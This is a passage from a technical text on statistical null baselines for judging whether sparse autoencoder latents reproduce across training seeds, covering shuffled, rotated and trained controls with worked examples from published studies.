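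Dictionary directions can spread over many dimensions even when the activations occupy only a few, as the physics networks show. Their layers have 128 units, but the activations have an effective rank of only 2.7 to 5.5. If the SAEs' 512 directions had been confined to about five dimensions, even unrelated dictionaries would match at about 0.95. *PhysSAE* reports matched cosines of 0.265 to 0.270 between seeds, compared with 0.255 for random dictionaries, which is no more than 2% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The directions must therefore still be spread over most of the 128 dimensions, perhaps because much of each direction remains from its random initialization.

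The few active dimensions affect the correlations between latents' activations, though. For each latent in these networks, every other seed had a latent whose activations correlated with its own at 0.81 to 0.86. *PhysSAE* concludes that the latents' behaviour reproduces even though their directions do not. But if the activations vary in only about five ways, all 512 latents respond to combinations of the same few quantities, so a search through them could find a close match for almost any latent, even an unrelated one. The study gives a random baseline for the cosines but not for these correlations, where chance agreement is likely to be much higher.

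## Shuffled and rotated comparisons

Random directions are a weak baseline for trained dictionaries, which form clusters, have firing patterns and lean towards the denser parts of activation space. A closer baseline keeps both trained dictionaries and breaks only the correspondence between them. Researchers do this in three ways that are easy to confuse:

| Operation | What stays the same | What breaks |
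|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the finished pairs | Every direction and activation | Which latent has which partner |
| Shuffle the inputs, then match again | How often and how strongly each latent fires | Which texts it fires on |
| Rotate one dictionary, then match again | The angles within each dictionary | The angles between the two dictionaries |

Both kinds of shuffle give a permutation null, and turning a dictionary gives a rotation null.

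### Why the null must repeat the search

Take two latents that each fire at strength 1 on two of four texts. The cosine between their activations is the number of texts they share, divided by two. If the latents are unrelated, they share both texts with probability 1/6, one text with probability 4/6 and none with probability 1/6, so the average cosine is 0.5. Picking the best of several unrelated candidates raises it quickly:

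| Unrelated candidates | Chance of a perfect match | Average best cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 42% | 0.71 |
| 10 | 84% | 0.92 |

A search through ten unrelated latents produces an average of 0.92 every time, so that score should be compared with the result of another search through ten candidates, not with the 0.5 for random pairs. Real studies use far more than four texts, which lowers the scores that arise by chance, but they also search through far more candidates, which raises them.

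In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on models that predict outcomes for intensive-care patients. Each latent has weights over 135 clinical variables, such as blood pressure and lactate. To compare dictionaries of 1,280 latents from three seeds, they ran Hungarian matching on these weights. Among candidates with a cosine above 0.7, they then chose the one whose activations over time were most similar. Their random baseline also chooses the candidate with the most similar activations over time, but it draws the candidates at random, regardless of their weights.

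| Score | Matched latents | Random baseline | Does the baseline repeat the search for this score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of variable weights | 0.724 | 0.034 | No |
| Pairs sharing two of their top three variables | 77% | 1.2% | No |
| Cosine of activations over time | 0.724 | 0.382 | Yes |

The twentyfold difference in the top row is not a fair comparison, because Hungarian matching selected the real pairs for their high cosine and the random pairs were not selected that way. The second row has the same problem. If a random candidate has a 1.2% chance of sharing two of a latent's top three variables, then about 15 of the 1,280 candidates will do so on average. Some latents would have many such candidates and others none, and each candidate can be matched only once. Even so, a search through an unrelated dictionary would find such a match for far more than 1.2% of latents.

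For activations over time, the baseline includes the search and reaches 0.382. The real score is still well above that at 0.724 ± 0.003, but the paper gives this same figure for both cosines, so one of them may be a copying error. Matched latents also tend to respond to the same patients, with a correlation of 0.41 compared with 0.09 for the baseline. The dictionaries probably have a good deal in common, but comparing 0.724 with 0.034 makes that seem much more surprising than it is.

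### A matching test that includes the search

Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, use a baseline that does repeat the matching. They trained SAEs on 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT to follow how its topics changed. Their monitoring system retrains the SAE when its reconstructions become too poor, so they needed to know which topics had carried over from the old dictionary to the new one. The test works as follows:

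1. Run both SAEs on the same posts and compute the cosine between the activations of every pair of latents.
2. In one SAE, shuffle each latent's activations across the posts, separately for each latent.
3. Recompute all the cosines and run Hungarian matching on them.
4. Repeat this many times, collect the matched cosines, and set a threshold τ that only a small share α of them exceed.
5. Link two latents in the real data only if their cosine is at least τ.

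A latent can have several links. Dai and colleagues call it a split when one old latent links to two new ones, and a merge when two old latents link to one new one.

Step 3 makes a large difference. Two dictionaries of 128 latents have 16,384 possible pairs. Suppose α is 5% (Dai and colleagues don't state their value). A threshold based on all the shuffled pairs would let through about 819 pairs by chance, more than six for every latent. A threshold based on the matched pairs would let through about six of the 128 matches, plus any strong pairs that the matching left out.

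Dai and colleagues used the test to compare a 128-latent SAE with two older methods. Against k-means, which sorts posts into clusters, 83 latents had exactly one counterpart, 39 took part in splits or merges, and six had none. Against principal components, the numbers were 76, 42 and 10. They conclude that the main topics don't depend on the method. Between the April 2024 and April 2025 dictionaries, a latent for Google Bard disappeared and one for Gemini appeared. Google had renamed the product, so a missing match can reflect a change in the wording of the posts rather than in what people were discussing.

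Shuffling is especially useful for sparse activations, where the formula for random directions can fail badly. If each latent fires on just one of 1,000 posts, two unrelated latents have a one-in-a-thousand chance of firing on the same post, which would give them a cosine of 1. A search through 4,096 such candidates would find a perfect match for 98% of latents. Shuffling the activations and matching again reproduces this chance level without a formula, because it keeps each latent's firing rate.

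The test applies the same threshold to every pair, but latents that fire often have higher cosines by chance, as the chapter on matching showed. The threshold will therefore be too lenient for common latents and too strict for rare ones. Separate thresholds for groups of latents with similar firing rates would fix this.

The full shuffle's other weakness is that it removes trends over time, which makes the null too low. Posts about emotional support, for example, became more common after May 2024. If two latents track different topics that both became more common late in the period, the shared trend alone would make them fire on the same posts slightly more often than chance. Shuffling only among posts from the same month would preserve this trend.

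### When shuffling finished pairs is enough

Shuffling partners after the matching is quicker, and it is fair when the pairs are chosen with one measurement and scored with a different one. Lan and colleagues chose pairs by activations and scored them by decoder directions, so their random pairings meet this condition. Li's control also meets it, because Li matched latents by direction and then tested whether removing either one changed an image model's output in the same way. None of the shuffled pairs passed this test.

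If the same cosines are used to choose the pairs and to score them, the shuffled pairs are random pairs that were not selected for high similarity, as in the clinical study. The chosen pairs are then almost certain to score higher.

A shuffle in the wrong place can also have no effect at all. Zhou and Salhan (2025), in *Linguistic Universals*, plan to compare SAEs from models that each learned a single language, using translations of the same sentences. They propose three baselines:

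- **Shuffling the order of one dictionary's latents before Hungarian matching.** This can't change the score, because the algorithm finds the best pairing whatever order the latents are in. Reordering the columns of the 3-by-3 example in the chapter on matching would still give 0.633.
- **Matching a model to a copy of itself with the latents in a different order.** This gives a perfect score. It is a useful check on the code but not a chance level.
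- **Shuffling the sentences.** This breaks the link between translations before the matching, so it is a valid permutation null.

### From a null to a calibrated score

With a null, one can rescale the real score so that zero means "no better than chance". *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) does this for comparisons of whole models. The Platonic representation hypothesis holds that neural networks become more alike as they improve, even if some process images and others text. The paper compares 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with matching captions.

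Let *X* and *Y* hold the two models' activations, with row *i* of each coming from the same image and caption. They shuffle the rows of *Y*, recompute the score, and repeat this *K* times. The threshold τ<sub>α</sub> is the (1 − α) quantile of the shuffled scores together with the real score, *s*<sub>obs</sub>. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s_{\mathrm{obs}}-\tau_\alpha}{s_{\max}-\tau_\alpha},\ 0\right),$$

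where *s*<sub>max</sub> is the highest possible score, usually 1. If chance alone reaches 0.80, a raw score of 0.90 becomes 0.10/0.20 = 0.5. This resembles the rescaling in the previous chapter, except that zero now sits near the top of the chance range instead of at its average.

They also compute a *p*-value, the share of scores at least as high as the real one:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : s^{(k)} \ge s_{\mathrm{obs}}\}}{K+1}.$$

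With 200 shuffles, *p* can't fall below 1/201, or about 0.005, which is low enough for testing one overall score. Testing each of 16,384 latents separately takes many more shuffles, because with only 200, about 80 unrelated latents would reach this minimum by chance.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common similarity score, needs calibration because it depends heavily on the width of the models. It compares the similarities between inputs in one model with those in the other. For two unrelated sets of random numbers with *d* dimensions and *n* inputs, the simplest version of CKA is roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.43 in 768 dimensions and 0.80 in 4,096. Real activations are less evenly spread, which lowers these values, but wider models can still look more alike just because they are wider.

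Mutual nearest neighbours (mKNN) measures the share of an input's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both models. Its chance level is 10/1,023, about 1%, regardless of width.

Searching for the best match inflates scores further. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, which gives deeper models more chances to score high by luck. Gröger and colleagues therefore apply each shuffle to all the layers at once and take the maximum again. In their simulations, calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still gave inflated scores. Matching latents between SAEs is a much larger search of the same kind, so researchers should also repeat the full matching after each shuffle.

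After calibration, most of the apparent convergence in CKA disappeared. The correlation between a language model's performance and its CKA score fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mKNN stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry. The remaining correlation of 0.45 could still reflect a weak global trend.

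*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that CKA and mKNN differ in two ways. CKA is global and uses exact distances, while mKNN is local and uses only the identity of the neighbours. To separate these two differences, the paper connects all the inputs in each model by a minimum spanning tree (the shortest network that links them all) and counts the links that two models share. Under the same calibration, this global score also rises with model performance. When the lengths of the shared links are also required to agree closely, the trend weakens at both the local and the global scale.

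Their result suggests that the important difference is between relations and distances. But a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. The "global" score is therefore partly local, so the result weakens the conclusion of Gröger and colleagues less than it may seem to.

### What shuffled inputs can't rule out

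A permutation test is valid only if the rows are exchangeable. If the two sets of activations were unrelated, every reordering of the rows would have to be as likely as the real order:

$$P(X, Y) = P(X, \pi(Y)) \quad \text{for every reordering } \pi.$$

Tokens from one document are usually not independent because they share a topic and a style. A latent for legal language and one for formal language may both fire throughout a contract, so a thousand tokens from ten contracts provide far less independent evidence than a thousand tokens from separate documents. Shuffling single tokens ignores this dependence and makes chance agreement look rarer than it is. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles for grouped data. For text, this could mean shuffling whole documents of equal length while keeping the token order within each.

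Even a valid test has a weak null hypothesis, because two SAEs given the same activations could hardly be independent. A latent for long words and one for rare words would easily score higher than a shuffled pair, because long words are often rare. The test can rule out that a match arose by luck in the search, but it can't rule out that the two latents represent different features that occur together, or that the dictionaries agree only because the activations vary in a few main ways.

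### Mixing units or turning the whole space

A random rotation can also break the correspondence, but the result depends on what one rotates. Rotating a layer's activations mixes its units with each other, which keeps the information in the layer but removes its individual axes. Rotating a whole dictionary within activation space keeps the angles between its directions but changes where they point.

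Hyvärinen and Ramkumar (2013), in *Testing Independent Component Patterns by Inter-Subject or Inter-Session Consistency*, used the mixing version long before anyone trained SAEs on language models. They wanted to know whether independent component analysis had found the same patterns in different people's brain scans. Part of their null hypothesis is that the method returns a random mixture of the true components. From the similarities γ between the components of different people, they estimate an effective number of dimensions,

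$$\tilde n = \frac{1}{\text{average of } \gamma^2},$$

and treat the components as random directions in a space of that size. They also correct for choosing the best of several partners. Neighbouring points in a brain scan are correlated, and they warn that treating those points as independent would underestimate chance similarity.

The same shortcut would let SAE researchers estimate the *d*<sub>eff</sub> from the previous chapter, and so set a stricter baseline, with very little computation. They need only the average squared cosine over all pairs of latents from two dictionaries. Genuine matches barely affect this average. If all 16,384 latents in each dictionary had a perfect partner, the matches would add only 1/16,384 to it, while the average for random directions in GPT-2 is 1/768.

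Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, brought a rotated baseline to the study of language models. They trained no SAEs but looked for single neurons that recur in five GPT-2 models with different seeds. For each neuron *i* in one model, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in another model over 100 million tokens. They then multiplied the other model's neuron activations, layer by layer, by a random matrix, which is approximately a rotation, and searched again among the mixtures. The difference, averaged over the other four models, is the excess correlation:

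$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{(m)} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}\Big).$$

Here ρ is the correlation with a real neuron in model *m*, and ρ̄ is the correlation with a random mixture. Both terms take a maximum, so the baseline also includes the search for the best match.

In GPT-2 medium, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) had an excess above 0.5, compared with 1.26% in Pythia 160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues say there is no principled cutoff, so these percentages are only a rough guide. Neurons above the cutoff tended to recur in every model compared. On average, their best correlation in the most similar model was only 0.105 higher than in the least similar one.

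This baseline preserves some relationship between the models, because a random mixture of another model's neurons still responds to the same text. A high excess therefore shows that individual neurons matter, beyond the information in the layer as a whole. Two models can share a feature even when the excess is low, if the feature is spread over many neurons in each. SAEs are designed to find features of this kind.

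Mixing also changes how the units fire. A sum of thousands of neurons has a roughly bell-shaped distribution, even if some of the neurons are inactive most of the time. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons that recur across runs are usually inactive but occasionally respond strongly. A random mixture matches such a neuron poorly partly because their activations are distributed differently, so the baseline is probably easier to beat for sparse neurons than for others.

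### Crowded latents and a rotated partner

Turning a whole dictionary has a simpler effect. If *Q* is the rotation, then

$$(Qb_i)\cdot(Qb_j) = b_i \cdot b_j,$$

so all the cosines within the dictionary stay the same. But each rotated direction is now equally likely to point anywhere, and its cosine with a latent in the other dictionary behaves exactly like the cosine between two random directions. The average best match is therefore close to the random-dictionary null, and slightly lower if the dictionary contains clusters, because ten near-copies offer little more choice than one direction. Rotation thus keeps the clustering that random directions lack, but it does nothing about two dictionaries leaning towards the same dense regions of activation space.

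This limits what Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) can conclude from the rotation null in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. They wanted to predict from a single run which latents would reappear in others. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia 70M, using three seeds. A latent counted as stable if it had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both other runs, and as unstable if it had no such match in either. With 64 active latents and a billion training tokens, about 64% of latents were stable.

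They computed six statistics for each latent and used AUROC to measure how well these separated stable latents from unstable ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen stable latent ranks above a randomly chosen unstable one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All six statistics | 0.869 |
| Neighbour crowding | 0.816 |
| Increase in reconstruction error when the latent is removed | 0.802 |
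| Average strength when it fires | 0.780 |
| How often it fires | 0.610 |

Neighbour crowding is the average cosine between a latent's direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Latents in crowded regions were more stable, although Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite. The pattern also held in a larger model. A classifier fitted on Pythia 70M scored 0.846 on Pythia 160M, close to the 0.852 scored by a classifier fitted on that model.

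Crowding and stability both depend on decoder cosines, so a latent in a crowded region might find a match simply because the other run has many directions nearby. To test this, Lim and colleagues rotated the other run's dictionary at random. No pair then reached a cosine of 0.7, so they labeled the latents with the highest cosines stable, keeping the share of stable latents the same as before. Crowding predicted these labels at chance (0.501), and they conclude that the original link between crowding and stability reflects real correspondence between runs.

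However, both outcomes were practically certain in advance. As the previous chapter showed, random directions almost never reach a cosine of 0.7 in several hundred dimensions. After a random rotation, the other dictionary's directions are as likely to land near an isolated latent as near a crowded one, so crowding can't predict the best match. The test rules out an effect of each dictionary's internal geometry alone. It doesn't rule out the more serious possibility that both runs crowd the same regions, because the rotation removes that overlap along with any true matches.

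Lim and colleagues also adjusted the cutoff for SAEs with 256 active latents, where only 3.4% of latents were stable. Dead latents partly explain this low share, but even among live latents only about 16% were stable. To set the new cutoff, they compared each latent with several random others in its own dictionary, recorded the highest cosine, and took the 95th percentile of these values. The share of latents with a match rose from at most 4.4% to at most 15%, still far below the 66 to 84% for SAEs with fewer active latents. The new cutoff is lenient because the null takes the highest cosine among only a few candidates, while the real matching takes it among 8,192. This leniency makes the low share of matches more convincing.

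Their best answer to the worry about crowding is the correlation between each stable latent's activations and those of its closest match in another run. The median correlation was 0.90 with either 64 or 128 active latents. It was at most 0.03 for the second-closest direction in the other run and for a random latent that fired equally often. They chose each match by direction but scored it by activations, so the search can't have inflated the 0.90 in the way it inflates a best cosine.

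With 64 active latents, the activations of matched latents had a correlation of 0.95 in the most crowded tenth and 0.87 in the most isolated tenth. If crowded latents were matching arbitrary neighbours, their activations should have agreed less than those of isolated latents. Lim and colleagues then counted a match only if its activations also had a correlation of at least 0.5 in both other runs. The six statistics predicted stability as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.872.

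## Controls trained on random networks, noise or frozen directions

Shuffling and rotation alter finished dictionaries, so they can't measure how similar two dictionaries become just because the same recipe fitted both to the same uneven data. Two SAEs may agree because the activations vary mostly along a few axes, or because "the" appears far more often than "lion" in the training data. The recipe can also create agreement, as the resets of dead latents did in Liu's experiment. To measure such effects, researchers need a trained control, an SAE trained by the usual recipe with one source of real structure removed. The null baseline is the agreement between two of these SAEs trained with different seeds.

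| Control | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen random decoder | Real activations and a learned encoder | Learned directions |
| Gaussian data with matched covariance | The activations' main axes of variation and a fully trained SAE | Words, contexts and sparse features |
| Untrained network | Real text, word frequencies and the network's architecture | Everything the network learned |

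From top to bottom, the controls generally leave two runs more to agree on, but the order isn't strict. The Gaussian data have the trained network's main axes of variation, which an untrained network lacks. Those axes could therefore explain why real dictionaries agree more than dictionaries trained on the untrained network.

### Frozen random directions

For the first control, Li freezes the decoder directions at their random starting values and trains only the encoder rows and biases. Two such SAEs with different seeds have unrelated decoder directions, so any score based on decoder cosines equals the random-dictionary null. The control is useful for scores that depend on activations, because two learned encoders can respond to the same inputs even when their decoders are unrelated.

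Freezing the decoder also made SAEs less sparse and their reconstructions less accurate on one layer of the image-and-text model SigLIP. Ordinary SAEs had 223 active latents per token and left 9.6% of the variance unexplained, while SAEs with frozen decoders had 929 active latents and left 14.0% unexplained. Latents that are active more often score higher by chance on some activation measures, so a fair null would need a stronger sparsity penalty on the frozen-decoder SAEs to match the number of active latents in ordinary SAEs.

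One could instead draw the frozen directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations, so that more of them lie near the main axes. This is easy, but it can give a null that is far too high. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a vision model in which a single axis holds 96% of the variance. Most directions drawn with that covariance lie close to the axis, and about 84% of the latents in one such dictionary would have a counterpart above 0.7 in another. The real SAEs for this model shared only 29% of their latents at that cutoff. One has to train a dictionary to find out how covariance affects it, because training doesn't spread directions in proportion to variance. This is presumably because a few latents can represent the dominant axis, which leaves the others free to represent the remaining variance.

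Reconstruction is a poor check on a control. The same model's SAEs, for example, explained 98.7% of the total variance but only about 66% of the variance outside the dominant axis.

### Noise with the right covariance

A Gaussian distribution has no structure beyond its mean and covariance. If every axis has the same variance, no direction is special and a good dictionary fits equally well after it is rotated, so runs with different starting weights should agree little beyond chance. With unequal variances, rotated dictionaries no longer fit equally well, and any agreement beyond chance between two SAEs trained on the noise must come from the covariance, the training recipe or the particular sample of noise they share.

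Li estimates the covariance of a layer's activations and draws as many Gaussian vectors with that covariance as there were training tokens. On the SigLIP layer, SAEs trained on this noise left 10.6% of its variance unexplained, close to the 9.6% for real activations, but they needed 819 active latents instead of 223. Real activations are therefore much easier to describe with a few directions.

Li matches latents from a real SAE to latents from an SAE trained on noise or one with a frozen random decoder. In both cases, almost none of the matched pairs had the same effect on the model. A null for agreement between two real runs would instead match latents from two noise-trained SAEs.

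A noise control would help interpret *PhysSAE*, which reports high correlations between latents from different seeds but gives no chance level for them. One could train two SAEs on noise with the same covariance as the physics networks' activations, run both on the same fresh noise, and measure how much correlation arises only because the activations vary along so few directions.

### An untrained GPT-2

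Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a randomly initialized GPT-2 with the same architecture and SAE settings. They call this a "dead-salmon" baseline, after a study that showed how a careless analysis of brain scans could find activity in a dead fish. Many latents from the trained GPT-2 stayed stable over a wide range of cosine cutoffs, but with the random network the stable share fell sharply and most latents were unstable.

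This comparison is more informative than the one by Lan and colleagues, who matched an SAE from a trained model with one from a randomized copy. All the SAEs in this control come from one random network, so their directions lie in the same space and could have matched. The runs also received activations in the same order, but this was evidently not enough to make their latents stable.

The result makes it unlikely that the recipe or the text alone produces the stable latents in the trained GPT-2. The trained network's covariance could still explain them, because randomizing the weights changes the covariance too. Scoring noise-trained SAEs for stability in the same way would test this explanation.

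Latents from the random GPT-2 could still get high automatic explanation scores, even though they did not recur from seed to seed.

### Why latents from random networks are easy to explain

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, studied these explanation scores in more detail. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on four altered versions of each:

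- the model at step 0, before any training;
- a model with every weight matrix redrawn as Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of the trained matrix;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token on input and output) left in place;
- the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of every input token's embedding, so that no word has a consistent representation.

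The explanation test marked certain tokens in a text and asked a language model which marks correctly showed where the latent fired. In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomized networks overlapped. Only the version with random input vectors scored close to chance. The gap between trained and randomized networks was clearer in the smallest model, consistent with an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues on one-layer transformers.

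A latent can do well on this test by firing on a single word, since few things are easier to explain. Random weights don't prevent this. If the input is a sparse sum of directions, *x* = *Dz*, then multiplying it by a random matrix *W* gives

$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

The directions have changed, but the sparse activations *z* are the same, so an SAE still has sparse structure to learn. A real network also contains nonlinear steps, which seemed to make data sparser in toy experiments. A small random network's outputs were nearly as sparse for Gaussian noise as for structured data. Heap and colleagues leave open whether language or the network's architecture contributes more.

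To look for a difference that the explanation scores missed, they measured how widely each latent's activation is spread over different tokens. If a share *p*<sub>*v*</sub> falls on token *v*, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v.$$

Entropy is zero for a latent that fires on only one token and higher for one that fires on many. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In the randomized models, it tended to be lower and didn't rise like this. But entropy is only a rough measure of abstraction, because a latent that fires on arbitrary tokens also scores highly. The version with random input vectors had high entropy in all layers.

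These findings make the collapse in GPT-2 slightly puzzling, because if a random network preserves the identity of each word, two runs should find many of the same single-word latents. The collapse may be partly due to the size of the SAEs, which had only 16,384 latents each, while GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. Different runs might give latents to different words or group the words differently, and each latent could still have a good explanation. This is probably not the full reason, since at least the most common words should have latents in both runs.

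### Good scores with directions that hardly move

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, tests whether standard quality scores show that an SAE has learned real features. It begins with artificial data made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active in each sample. The SAEs had the right number of latents and target sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

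The SAEs mostly found the most common directions, which helps explain the gap. At the frequencies set in the experiment, the most common 9% of directions account for about 59% of all activations, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. An explained variance of 71% is also modest compared with the 85% that the same study's SAEs reached on Google's Gemma 2 2B.

But rarity can't explain everything. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK found three of the 3,200 at a cosine above 0.8. BatchTopK still explained about 67% of the variance.

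There is no list of correct directions for real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three controls. The first has a frozen decoder. The second has a frozen encoder, so its random rows largely determine when each latent fires, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder. The third has a "soft-frozen" decoder, whose directions can move as long as their cosine similarity with their random starting directions stays at or above 0.8.

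The main comparison reports 0.87 for the controls against 0.90 for trained SAEs on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing (how well a single latent detects a known concept), and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The last of these tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without altering others. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

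| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder, matched covariance | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen decoder, uniform directions | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.562 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

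No single control does as well as the trained SAE. A frozen decoder scores 0.69 on probing but is poor at editing, and the soft-frozen decoder scores 0.73 on editing but is worse at probing. Across both models and all the layers tested, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three seeds per SAE, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two methods are equal.

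The editing score also has a high floor. It averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. One control on Llama 3 8B failed completely, with zero explained variance and probing at chance, and still scored 0.485. Fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on Llama and on a later layer of Gemma, so the editing results there can hardly separate good SAEs from useless ones. On Gemma's layer 12, where the test can separate them, a frozen decoder scored 0.55, much closer to the floor than to the trained SAE's 0.72.

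The soft-frozen decoder does match the trained SAE on editing, but it is less random than it looks. Suppose *a* is a latent's starting direction and *y* is a perpendicular direction that represents a real feature. The latent can move to

$$v = 0.8\,a + 0.6\,y,$$

which satisfies the constraint and has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the best of the dictionary's 73,728 random directions would typically reach only about 0.09. With a stricter limit of 0.95, a latent can still reach a cosine of 0.31 with the feature, and explained variance was 0.69, compared with 0.43 for uniform directions that couldn't move at all. A small learned tilt seems to do much of the work.

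Korznikov and colleagues see the soft-frozen decoder's success as support for "lazy training", in which an SAE reduces its error through small adjustments to random directions. They found that after 5% of its training, an ordinary JumpReLU SAE still had most of its directions close to where they started, but it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end. This agrees with Liu's finding that reconstruction levels off long before dictionaries from different seeds agree.

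Differences as small as 0.69 against 0.72 are hard to interpret in any case. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests, and found that two of its scores should not be used. The pooled dictionary built by Gerasimov and colleagues did slightly worse than an ordinary SAE on those same two scores. The other scores varied more when Chanin re-evaluated the same SAE with a new seed, and distinguished between SAEs less well, than researchers had assumed.

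### Quality and agreement are different measurements

Explained variance, interpretability, probing and editing each describe one dictionary, so they don't show whether a second run would produce the same latents. The frozen baselines therefore don't refute Paulo and Belrose's 42% or the 0.82 that Song and colleagues report, and they can't serve as the null for either number.

The soft-frozen decoder makes the difference concrete. Take two runs with unrelated starting directions *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub>, and suppose a latent in each leans as far as it can towards the same feature *y*. Their cosine is

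$$(0.8\,a_1 + 0.6\,y)\cdot(0.8\,a_2 + 0.6\,y) \approx 0.36.$$

This is about four times the chance level, so an average such as MMCS would detect the shared tilt, but a cutoff of 0.7 would count the latents as different. Two soft-frozen SAEs could do well on most quality tests and share almost no latents.

A cross-run test could thus detect a problem with a dictionary that had good quality scores, as it did for the random GPT-2. It can't replace those scores, because two runs can agree on useless directions. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

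### Between a trained network and a random one

An untrained network is an imprecise control because it removes many learned properties at once. Agreement above this baseline shows that training the network matters, but it might come from learned word vectors, the activations' covariance or features that the network computes in context. Some researchers also dispute what a good score on a random network means. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that interpretability researchers accepted the findings of Heap and colleagues but attributed them partly to the explanation method. The commenter was not surprised that SAEs might learn features of the data instead of features of the model.

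The altered Pythia models could help separate these causes. Redrawing the weights at their trained scale gave results closer to those of the trained model than using the step-0 weights did, so part of the difference between a trained and an untrained network may come from the size of the weights. Keeping the trained embeddings preserves what the model learned about single words. Heap and colleagues used these versions to compare quality scores, but one could also train dictionaries with several seeds on each version and measure how often latents recur.

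Another option is to keep the network's word-level structure and replace only the effect of context. Let *m*<sub>*w*</sub> be the average activation for token *w* at some layer, and let Σ<sub>within</sub> be the average covariance of the activations around these token averages. For each position *t* in the text, with token *w*(*t*), draw

$$\tilde{x}_t = m_{w(t)} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma_{\mathrm{within}}).$$

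These artificial activations have the same word frequencies, word averages and overall covariance as the real ones. Two SAEs trained on them could agree on a latent for "lock", but they could not learn one for "so as to". If SAEs trained on real activations agreed much more than SAEs trained on these, the extra agreement would have to come from structure that word averages and covariance leave out, such as features that depend on context.

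The control would be especially useful for results like those of Wang and colleagues, whose closest matches between Pythia and Mamba were mostly latents for single tokens. But it would be too strict a test of whether agreement is real, because a latent for a single token can be a good feature. Its averages would also be unreliable for rare tokens, where runs tend to disagree most.

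## Runs that share a starting point or data

A null baseline treats two runs as unconnected, apart from the structure it is designed to preserve. But runs often start from the same weights, read the same text in the same order, or continue from the same earlier SAE. Some of their agreement may come from what they share, so a score far above chance doesn't show that the second run learned the features independently.

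### What a shared seed fixes

Gao and colleagues start each decoder direction at random and point the matching encoder row the same way. The seed determines these directions, so two SAEs of equal size with the same seed have identical dictionaries before training. Suppose a latent starts at *a* in both runs and ends at

$$v_1 = c\,a + s\,y_1, \qquad v_2 = c\,a + s\,y_2, \qquad c^2 + s^2 = 1,$$

where *y*<sub>1</sub> and *y*<sub>2</sub> are perpendicular to *a* and to each other. The cosine between the two latents is *c*², which is at least 0.7 whenever *c* is at least 0.84. Each latent can therefore turn 33 degrees away from the start, in unrelated directions, and the pair still passes the usual cutoff.

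Comparing the numbers of matched latents is a quick check for a shared starting point. If two dictionaries have unrelated orders, a one-to-one matching will on average pair only one latent with the latent of the same number, whatever the width. Hundreds of such pairs would suggest a shared start. Paulo and Belrose give five example pairs from SAEs with different seeds, and none has matching numbers (latent 12314 is paired with 6024, for instance). Latents with matching numbers could still be meaningful, since two latents that start together may move to the same real feature, but a run with a different start might have missed that feature.

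### One seed for all of Gemma Scope

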